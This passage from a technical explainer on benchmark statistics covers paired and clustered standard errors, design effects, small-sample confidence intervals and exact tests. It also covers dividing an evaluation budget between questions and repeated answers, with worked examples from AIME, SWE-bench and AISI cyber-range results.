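The reduction of one half also requires zero prediction noise. With one answer per question, each model in this example adds a prediction variance of 1/6. The unpaired variance is then 1/2 and the paired variance is 5/12, so pairing reduces the variance by only a sixth.

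### More than two models

Ranking six models involves 15 pairwise comparisons, and each test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and at least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19% of 2,000 trials. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

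Another option is to first test whether the models differ at all, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It separates variation between questions from variation between models, and with two models it is equivalent to the paired test. Its false-positive rate in the simulation was 5%. In the MMLU-Pro data, five pairs differed significantly but only three remained significant after correction, so the number of comparisons mattered more there than pairing did.

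### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far are for unrelated questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of marks, divided by n². For unrelated questions, the covariance between two different questions is zero. For questions in the same group, or cluster, the evaluator has to estimate it and add it in. The clustered standard error is

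$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2$$

where c runs over the clusters and i over the questions in each one. In words: subtract the overall average from every mark, add up the results within each cluster, square each total, add the squares and divide by n². Squaring a cluster's total multiplies the marks of different questions together, which is how the covariance enters. If every cluster holds a single question, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error.

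To compare two models, the evaluator applies this to the differences. Suppose that the ten questions in the table above come in pairs on five passages: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The differences within the pairs add up to 0, 0, 2, −1 and 0. Subtracting 2 × 0.1 from each gives −0.2, −0.2, 1.8, −1.2 and −0.2, whose squares add up to 4.8. The clustered standard error is √(4.8 / 100) = 0.219, or 21.9 points, against 17.0 without clustering. It is larger mainly because both of A's wins came from the same passage. (Five clusters are too few for a reliable estimate in practice.)

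Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for single-model scores on three real benchmarks. The table's last column uses his ratios to show how many unrelated questions would give the same precision, as a share of the benchmark's length.

| Benchmark | Questions in one cluster | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | About one paragraph | 3.05 | 11% |
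| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 1.88 | 28% |
| RACE-H | About one exam passage | 1.10 | 83% |

Repeated answers to one question form a cluster too. If each question has K answers, the clustered formula gives the same standard error as averaging the answers to each question first and working with the n averages. (Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold ratio to repeated sampling of this kind, but it comes from DROP's paragraphs.)

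Clustering widens the error bar of a single score, but its effect on a comparison depends on the design. When both models answer every question in a cluster, subtracting their scores cancels any difficulty that affects both equally. Clustering then widens the error bar of the difference only to the extent that the gap between the models varies from cluster to cluster, and that variation may be small.

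### The design effect

Survey statisticians summarize the cost of clustering in one number, the design effect. It is the true variance of an average divided by the variance that the same number of unrelated observations would give. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For clusters of m questions in which any two marks have a correlation of ρ, it is

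$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

When questions come in clusters of m, correlation between scores in the same cluster multiplies the variance of the mean score by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, and the effective number of questions is n divided by the design effect.

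*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9. For comparing one group of prompts with another, the 2,400 answers were therefore equivalent to only 407 independent ones. This reduction doesn't apply when comparing the models, because every model answered every prompt and the prompts' shared effects cancel.

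*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is far more clustered. It contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.90 between questions on the same rule. The design effect is about 40, so several thousand questions give only as much precision as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. None of the four closest comparisons among the leading models was significant once the analysis treated each rule as one observation.

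### Spending a budget on sources or on questions

An evaluator with a fixed number of questions can draw them from many sources or a few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this choice using GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, had a small maths model attempt each one 16 times, and compared the score on each draw with the score on the whole pool.

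| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula does not account for templates. With ten templates, they excluded the true value about half the time. Roughly three quarters of the variance in success rates was between templates, so adding variants of the same template helped little. With that much variance between templates, going from five variants per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

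With ρ = 0.74 and ten variants per template, the textbook formula predicts a standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times that of the 100-template design. On questions that Qiu had kept out of the estimate of ρ, the measured ratio was 3.5. The discrepancy came from the limited supply of templates. Drawing 30 templates out of 40 leaves much less to chance than drawing 30 from an unlimited supply, so the 100-template design was more precise than the formula implied. For t of T sources, with V of the N problems in each, the corrected variance is, in simplified form,

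$$\mathrm{Var} = \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t} + \left(1 - \frac{V}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tV} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{tV}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² the variance between problems from one source, and σ_a² the noise from repeated attempts. If the evaluator uses every source, the first term disappears. Qiu's full version also accounts for difficulty levels. It predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

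The correction applies when predicting how much scores will vary around the score on a fixed pool. Qiu widens an ordinary interval by the textbook factor instead, because that interval has no finite-pool correction. With ten templates, the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points becomes 3.4 × 2.77 = 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Widening the intervals restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. It did not work for the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates reached only 76%.

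Tasks from the same software repository are much less alike than problems from the same maths template. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories, and across 129 public submissions the typical correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two repositories gave a standard deviation 1.25 times that of 40 tasks drawn at random, so they were only as precise as 40 / 1.25² ≈ 26 random tasks. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it changed the mix of tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly more precise than random selection, because only ten repositories had enough tasks and this design used most of them.

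Planning of this kind can take very little compute. The published results of ten earlier submissions predicted the loss of precision from using two repositories to within 3% for a typical new system, and the results of three submissions were nearly as accurate. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu had to run his own pilot, which took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. The pilot would be worthwhile only if he reused the result.

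Earlier results also help because a few clusters provide little information about how clusters differ. When a bootstrap resampled whole repositories, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

Qiu measured the spread of single scores. He warns that a 10-point difference between candidate models on ten templates can be noise. This is right if each candidate is tested on its own draw of templates. If all candidates are tested on the same 100 problems, part of the template effect cancels, and the relevant ρ is the correlation of the differences.

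### Choosing the clusters

Kotawala calculated that correlation for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The median was only 0.001, but subjects average 859 questions, so even that nearly doubles the variance. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points. Accounting for clustering reduced that gap from about 15 standard errors to 2.6, because the lead came mainly from particular subjects. The 1.9-point gap between fifth and sixth place fell from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power. By that standard, four of the nine gaps between models with adjacent ranks were unresolved before clustering and six afterwards.

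Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on the claim. Anthropic advises clustering on whatever unit is sampled, such as the passage. If the claim is about tests with the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are fixed, and differences between them are not noise. If the claim extends to other subjects, the 14 are a sample and should be treated as clusters, but 14 is a small number of clusters.

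Qiu shows on MATH-500 that an evaluator can easily mistake differences in the mix of problems for evidence that questions are related. He divided the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty and built test sets from 12 whole groups at a time. The design-effect formula predicted a standard deviation 3.1 times the baseline, the measured figure was 2.9, and widening the intervals raised their coverage from 58% to 95%. When he kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, however, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. The scores had varied because some test sets contained more hard problems than others.

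The formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, so a good fit is not evidence that questions share a source. Qiu advises first holding the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed, then estimating ρ for whatever still varies between draws. Kotawala's most pessimistic result, for example, came from grouping questions into four difficulty bands, which left all nine gaps unresolved. A new edition of MMLU-Pro would normally keep a similar mix of easy and hard questions, so grouping by difficulty exaggerates the uncertainty.

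## Benchmarks with few questions

Benchmarks of difficult work are often small because good questions are expensive to write. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives a cost of about $2 million for CUAD, a test of contract reading with 510 expert-labelled documents. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine learning, has 75 competitions, and each American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems. Random error is large on benchmarks of this size, and the usual 95% confidence interval understates it.

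### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent question scores is approximately normally distributed. The standard error formula also uses the observed score in place of the true accuracy, which is unknown. Both approximations cause little error when a benchmark has thousands of questions.

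When a benchmark has few questions, the normal-approximation formula for a 95% confidence interval can give absurd results. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 of 20 right, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to published results from a 20-question test in which agents spell out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter.

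The interval also misses the true accuracy too often. A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets every question right on a ten-question benchmark 35% of the time, and the interval then has no width and excludes 90%. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy only 65% of the time for this model.

Bowyer and colleagues measured this failure in simulations. They drew 100 true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

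The 92.5% is an average over easy and hard benchmarks. With 100 questions, the binomial formula gives a coverage of 94% when a model's true accuracy is 50%, but only 88% when it is 95%. The error is therefore largest on benchmarks where models get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right.

The problem is worse when questions are related. In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions into clusters of varying difficulty. With little data, the clustered standard error described earlier still gave intervals that missed the true accuracy too often. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster had the right coverage at every dataset size.

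### Better intervals for one score

The Wilson interval corrects the second shortcut. For each possible true accuracy p, it uses the standard error that p itself would produce, and it keeps every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$\frac{\bar{s} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

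with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The limits never leave the range from 0 to 1, and a perfect score gives a lower limit of n/(n + z²). *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in generated text, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 trials, for which the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%. In the ten-question example above, the Wilson interval contains the true 90% about 93% of the time.

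A rougher correction by Agresti and Coull gives much of the same benefit. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes it as adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the ordinary formula.

The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the accuracy might be before anyone sees the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers to n unrelated questions, the distribution of the accuracy θ becomes

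$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + c,\; 1 + n - c)$$

and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The prior has the same effect as one extra correct answer and one extra wrong one, so it matters with ten questions and hardly at all with a thousand.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage for any true accuracy, at the price of greater width.

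| Interval | 3 of 10 correct | 6 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2–58% | 30–90% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 72–100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 11–61% | 31–83% | 72–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7–65% | 26–88% | 69–100% |

Bowyer and colleagues gave the Bayesian intervals an advantage in their simulations by drawing the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the intervals assume. To check the effect of this choice, they also drew accuracies from other distributions, such as ones where the model usually does well or badly. The Bayesian intervals were then somewhat less accurate, but they generally still contained the true accuracy at least as often as intervals based on the normal approximation. The version for related questions needs further assumptions about how much accuracy varies between clusters, and a benchmark with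 few clusters provides little evidence for checking them.

Miller argues for the normal approximation because one formula handles single scores, paired differences, related questions and partial credit. It loses almost no accuracy on large benchmarks. For a model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the normal interval is 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%. Wang accepts the approximation for benchmarks with more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that it works when its assumptions hold, but they recommend the alternatives for benchmarks of any size because nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough.

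For a single right-or-wrong score, the Wilson interval is just as easy to use as Miller's formulas and never much worse. But it doesn't apply directly when an evaluator averages several answers per question, because the marks are then fractions. Miller's formulas can be used there, and they remain the practical choice on a benchmark of several hundred questions.

### Exact tests for two models

When two models answer the same questions once each, McNemar's exact test treats each of the m questions that only one of them gets right as a coin toss. If the model with fewer such wins has w of them, the two-sided p-value is

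$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{w}\binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose that on a 30-question test, A alone is right on seven questions and B alone on one. The gap is 20 points. The normal approximation from the last section gives z = 6/√8 = 2.1 and a p-value of 0.034, but the exact test gives 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070.

The exact test is conservative because the number of wins must be a whole number. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one, which gives 0.039 here. On a 30-question test, a gap must be at least six questions (20 points) to be significant by the exact test, and at least five by the mid-p version.

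In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 questions and sampled small sets from the results of large benchmarks. He recommends the Wilson interval for one score, McNemar's mid-p test for comparing two models, and Bonett and Price's interval for the size of the difference between them. Bonett and Price's interval adds one to the number of questions each model alone answered correctly, and two to the total number of questions, before applying the paired formula. If one model alone is correct on seven of 30 questions and the other alone is correct on one, the interval runs from 0.5 to 37 percentage points.

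Arawjo's results partly contradict Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend their own Bayesian method for paired comparisons. In his simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better than the Bayesian method, which got worse above about 125 questions. His tests used a wider range of data, so the simpler Bonett–Price interval has stronger support for paired right-or-wrong results. The two studies agree about the bootstrap. In Arawjo's paired tests, no bootstrap interval reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 questions.

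If the two models made separate sets of attempts, Fisher's exact test replaces McNemar's. It takes the total number of successes as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them so unevenly. If A succeeds in a of n_A attempts and B in b of n_B, the probability of exactly that division between equally good models is

$$\frac{\binom{n_A}{a}\binom{n_B}{b}}{\binom{n_A+n_B}{a+b}}$$

The two-sided p-value adds up this probability for the observed division and every other division that is no more likely.

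### Three attempts in ten against six in ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 in 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

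The success rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals are wide, at 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. The probability of this exact division of nine successes under Fisher's test is 120 × 210 / 167,960 = 0.15. Adding the other divisions that are no more likely gives a p-value of 0.37. With 3 of 10 for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 for a significant difference. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, detecting the difference with 80% power using Fisher's test would take nearly 50 attempts per checkpoint.

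A Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate on this network. This sounds more encouraging than a p-value of 0.37, partly because of the prior. Bowyer and colleagues explain that Fisher's test corresponds to a sceptical prior that adds one success to the older checkpoint's record and one failure to the newer one's. With that prior, the probability falls to 82%. Both analyses suggest an improvement but do not establish one.

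AISI had further evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had never completed it. If the older checkpoint also made ten attempts on that network, the p-value for that comparison alone would be 0.21. But all ten attempts on "The Last Ones" were on one network, so they don't measure the completion rate on others.

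### Mathematics contests

Many papers on training reasoning models report results on AIME'24, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open-weight models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers.

They describe the standard deviation of the scores as 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a true standard deviation above the 9.1 points calculated earlier, and the largest AIME'24 standard deviation in their table of ten-run results is 8.9.

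DeepSeek's R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters, a popular starting model for further training, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs of the same model would differ by 10 points or more about 14% of the time. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three models trained further from it, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' repeated runs, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, so almost all of the reported gain on that benchmark disappeared.

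DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same start, did hold up. It averaged 37.0%, a lead of 8.3 points, or about 3.2 standard errors on these problems with ten runs of each model. On AIME'25 it led by 8.0 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues are sometimes too strict with the other models. Their main chart compares gains with the spread of single runs, which is the right comparison for a single-run claim but not for an average of ten. They class STILL-3 as no significant improvement, but it led R1-Distill by 6.0 points on AIME'24, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a gain on those 30 problems. On AIME'25 it led by only 1.7 points, well within the noise, so their doubt about a general improvement is reasonable.

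One recommendation is to use at least ten runs on small benchmarks, and many researchers now use more. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) averages 32 answers per problem on three contests to reduce the variance that comes from their small size. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 32 answers lowers the standard error on 30 problems from 9.1 points to 5.4. Even unlimited answers would only lower it to 5.3, because the data noise from the choice of problems would remain. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore treats the problem, rather than the answer, as the unit in its significance tests.

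Scores still vary somewhat between repeated evaluations, even with many answers. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on a Harvard–MIT contest in three evaluations that each averaged eight answers per problem. Its average over four contests varied much less, from 34.0% to 35.3%. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can give different results.

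*TGRL* (2026) repeated its evaluations five times, with 16 answers per problem each time. Standard deviations were typically 1 to 4 points, and its method led a standard training method on AIME by 3.0 to 6.9 points. The paper presents this as evidence that its gains are robust, but the repeats support that claim only for the problems tested.

The uncertainty about how a model would score on other problems is much larger. *STEPS* (2026) resampled the problems themselves and obtained a 95% interval of 62.7% to 89.4% around an AIME'24 score of 77.1%. Bootstrap intervals usually understate uncertainty with so few problems, so even this 27-point range may be too narrow. *STEPS* declines to draw conclusions from a gap on a single AIME contest. A paired comparison of two models would remove part of this uncertainty.

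### Can a few very hard tasks be enough?

Tasks that take people many hours are expensive to build and run, so agent benchmarks contain few of them. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time an expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Its test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and AISI reports large upper error bars on its estimate for the model.

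If the six tasks are treated as a random sample, the Wilson interval for six successes in six is 61% to 100%. A model that completes all six could therefore still have a true success rate below the 80% threshold. It would have to complete at least 16 such tasks without a failure to raise the lower limit to 80%. AISI notes that a larger set of tasks could move its estimates in either direction. METR, a research non-profit, makes similar estimates for software tasks. Reportedly, only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and its interval for one model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

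A common defence of small agent benchmarks is that nobody can solve their tasks by guessing. A model might answer a four-option question correctly by luck, but it cannot produce a working attack on a 32-step network that way. Wang accepts this reasoning in the extreme case where a model solves an important open problem. Nobody would object that the sample size was one, because the prior probability of success was close to zero, which makes a single success very informative.

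For the same reason, he argues, such a test will nearly always end in failure and reveal almost nothing. Once models regularly solve some of the tasks, success is no longer surprising and the usual statistical standards apply. Scores can also vary randomly without any guessing. If someone took two models' answers to a set of hard tasks and picked one of the two at random for each task, the score would vary from one draw to the next even though neither model had guessed.

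In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and one success was enough to establish that it could. The results don't establish that its success rate is higher than that of the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, a difference for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21.

Wang suggests that smaller and harder evaluations will need to get more information from each task than a single pass or fail. AISI does this by also counting the steps completed. Out of 32 steps, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. The steps within an attempt are not independent, since a model that gets stuck early can't try the later ones, so any error bar on those averages has to treat each attempt as one observation.

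## How many questions and how many answers

An evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable effect before running any model. The calculation requires the number of questions, the number of answers to each, and rough values for the data noise and prediction noise. The evaluator can also choose the size of difference to detect and solve for the number of questions needed.

### The sample-size formula

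Miller gives the formula for a paired comparison of models A and B on n unrelated questions. Its inputs are:

- δ, the true difference in accuracy that the evaluation should detect
- α, the false-positive rate, usually 5%
- β, the probability of missing a true difference of δ, so that the power is 1 − β
- ω², the data variance of the difference, which is how much the gap between the two models' success probabilities varies from question to question
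- σ_A² and σ_B², the average prediction variance of one answer from each model
- K_A and K_B, the number of answers per question from each model

Averaging K answers divides a model's prediction variance by K, so the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}, \qquad v = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

where v is the total variance of the score difference on one question.

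Let z_p be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The test finds a significant difference when the observed gap is larger than z_{α/2} standard errors. If the true gap is δ, the observed gap varies around δ, and it exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − β when δ is z_β standard errors above the threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

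and solving for n gives the number of questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum is 2.80, and its square is 7.85.

In Miller's first example, the models have no prediction noise and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points. With the corrected data variance of 1/12, this takes 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.03² ≈ 727 questions. Miller gets 969 because he uses 1/9, and he advises that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That is too few for models that sample one answer per question. If each model has a prediction variance of 1/6, as in his other examples, the total variance is 5/12 and the evaluator needs about 3,630 questions.

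His second example has 198 questions and includes this prediction noise. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √((5/12)/198) = 12.9 points. Ten answers reduce the total variance to 1/12 + 1/30 and the detectable effect to 6.8 points. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5.) Four answers would give 8.1 points and unlimited answers 5.7, so most of the improvement comes from the first few answers.

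The two models can give different numbers of answers per question. If model A is an established baseline with hundreds of published answers to each question, its prediction noise is close to zero, and a single answer per question from model B gives a detectable effect of 10.0 points instead of 12.9. If the evaluator has to pay for both models and their prediction variances are similar, the best ratio of answers is the inverse square root of the price ratio, so a model that costs nine times as much per answer should answer a third as often.

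When questions come in related clusters, Miller uses the same formula with cluster-adjusted versions of ω² and σ². An evaluator who estimates them from a subset of the benchmark should sample whole clusters, because sampling scattered questions would miss most of the correlation within clusters.

### Detectable effects at four benchmark sizes

The next table uses Wang's rule of thumb that the paired variance with one answer per question is about p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. At 50% accuracy this is 0.25. All figures after the first column are in points.

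| Questions | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap | Detectable effect, 50% accuracy | Detectable effect, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 198 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The second and third columns are also for 50% accuracy.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a single full run of each model can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, has fewer than 100 tasks and is closer to the first row. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are the same 250 maths problems in several languages, so the smallest difference it can detect could be larger than the figure in the last row. Detecting a 1-point difference at 50% accuracy takes about 19,600 unrelated questions.

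### More questions or more answers

Suppose that each model can give a fixed total of N answers, which the evaluator divides among n questions with K answers each. If both models have prediction variance σ², substituting n = N/K gives

$$SE^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2/K}{n} = \frac{\omega^2 K + 2\sigma^2}{N}$$

The prediction noise depends only on the total number of answers, but the data noise grows with K, the number of answers per question, because a fixed budget then covers fewer questions. The best use of the budget is therefore to ask as many questions as possible and collect one answer to each. With 1,000 answers per model and the variances from Miller's second example, the smallest detectable effect is 5.7 points for 1,000 questions answered once, 7.7 points for 200 questions answered five times, and 9.6 points for 100 questions answered ten times.

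Most evaluators use an existing benchmark and can't add questions to it. If the benchmark here had only 198 questions, a budget of 1,000 answers would allow five per question, and the detectable effect would fall from 12.9 points with one answer per question to 7.7. The budget should therefore cover every question once before any are repeated. If an evaluator makes a claim only about these 198 questions, ω² can be left out, and ten answers per question then give a detectable effect of 3.6 points.

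Repeats eventually stop helping when the number of questions is very small. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play each other in five two-player games, including an auction and a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce. They applied Miller's formula with opponents in place of questions, but each pair of models shared only eight opponents. The proportion of the 45 pairs with a detectable gap levelled off at about 150 repetitions per opponent, and in some games the gaps never became detectable.

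With eight opponents, the smallest detectable effect is 2.80 × √(ω²/8), or about ω, even with unlimited repetition. Two models are therefore distinguishable only if their average gap is at least as large as the gap's typical variation between opponents. Adding opponents would have helped more than adding repetitions. Mammadli and colleagues' reported proportions are probably too high, because the threshold for eight observations is about 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96, and their calculation does not correct for 45 comparisons.

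### When questions cost money

The authors of a new benchmark can add questions, but they have to pay for them. If a question costs c_q and an answer costs c_a, comparing two models on n questions costs n(c_q + 2Kc_a). For a fixed budget, the squared standard error is proportional to

$$\left(\omega^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\right)(c_q + 2Kc_a) = \omega^2 c_q + 4\sigma^2 c_a + 2K\omega^2 c_a + \frac{2\sigma^2 c_q}{K}$$

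Only the last two terms depend on K, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 c_q}{\omega^2 c_a}}$$

Suppose writing a question costs as much as 100 answers, and the variances are again 1/12 and 1/6. Then K* = √(2 × 100) ≈ 14. The table shows what an evaluator could do with a budget equal to the price of 12,800 answers.

| Answers per question | Questions affordable | Detectable effect (points) |
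|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 116 | 10.1 |
| 14 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 80 | 9.6 |

Collecting only one answer per question wastes most of the money here, because a question costs far more than an answer. The exact number of answers per question matters little near the optimum, and five are nearly as good as 14.

The calculation assigns the full cost of each question to one comparison, but benchmark authors usually expect many people to use their questions. Spreading the cost over 100 comparisons lowers c_q to the price of one answer and K* to 1.4.

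### Tests of the rule

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derived the same formula for a single model's score and measured its inputs. Sixteen models attempted 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little prediction noise to remove. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

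The ratio of prediction variance to data variance was about 0.28, so their optimal number of runs per problem is 0.53 × √(c_q/c_a). This formula reaches 1 when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and they conclude that repeated runs are worthwhile above that ratio. But because the number of runs must be a whole number, two runs beat one only when the ratio exceeds about seven. Five runs are optimal at a ratio of about 88. Using five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% compared with the optimum if the true ratio were ten times higher, and by 9% if it were a tenth as high.

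These results seem to conflict with Wang's finding that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise because Zhou and colleagues studied single scores, while Wang studied paired differences, in which much of the data noise cancels. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, Zhou and colleagues report data variances of 0.188 and 0.203 and prediction variances of 0.055 and 0.041. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' success probabilities, the data variance of the difference, ω², would be 0.078 and the combined prediction variance 0.096. Unlimited repeats would then narrow the interval for the difference by about a third, compared with roughly 10% for either model's own score. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which produces less prediction noise than the higher settings common in repeated sampling.

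Wang's measurements imply much larger values of K*. On MATH500, σ² was typically more than twice ω², so a question that costs as much as 100 answers would justify at least 14 answers per model. For the two training runs he compared on SWE-bench Verified, σ² was about 18 times ω², and the same calculation gives 42. If questions are free, one answer per question is still best in both cases, but repeating questions increases the standard error less when data noise is low. Using a fifth as many questions and collecting five answers to each would increase the standard error by about 5% in the SWE-bench comparison and by up to 34% on MATH500.

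Messing tested his method for dividing a budget on MMLU, with a pilot of 30 questions and 170 more in reserve. The method added new questions until all 170 were used, then added new wordings of the prompt. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving once they ran out. A new wording is a better use of the budget than another answer to the same prompt, because it also produces a new answer and so reduces both prompt noise and prediction noise.

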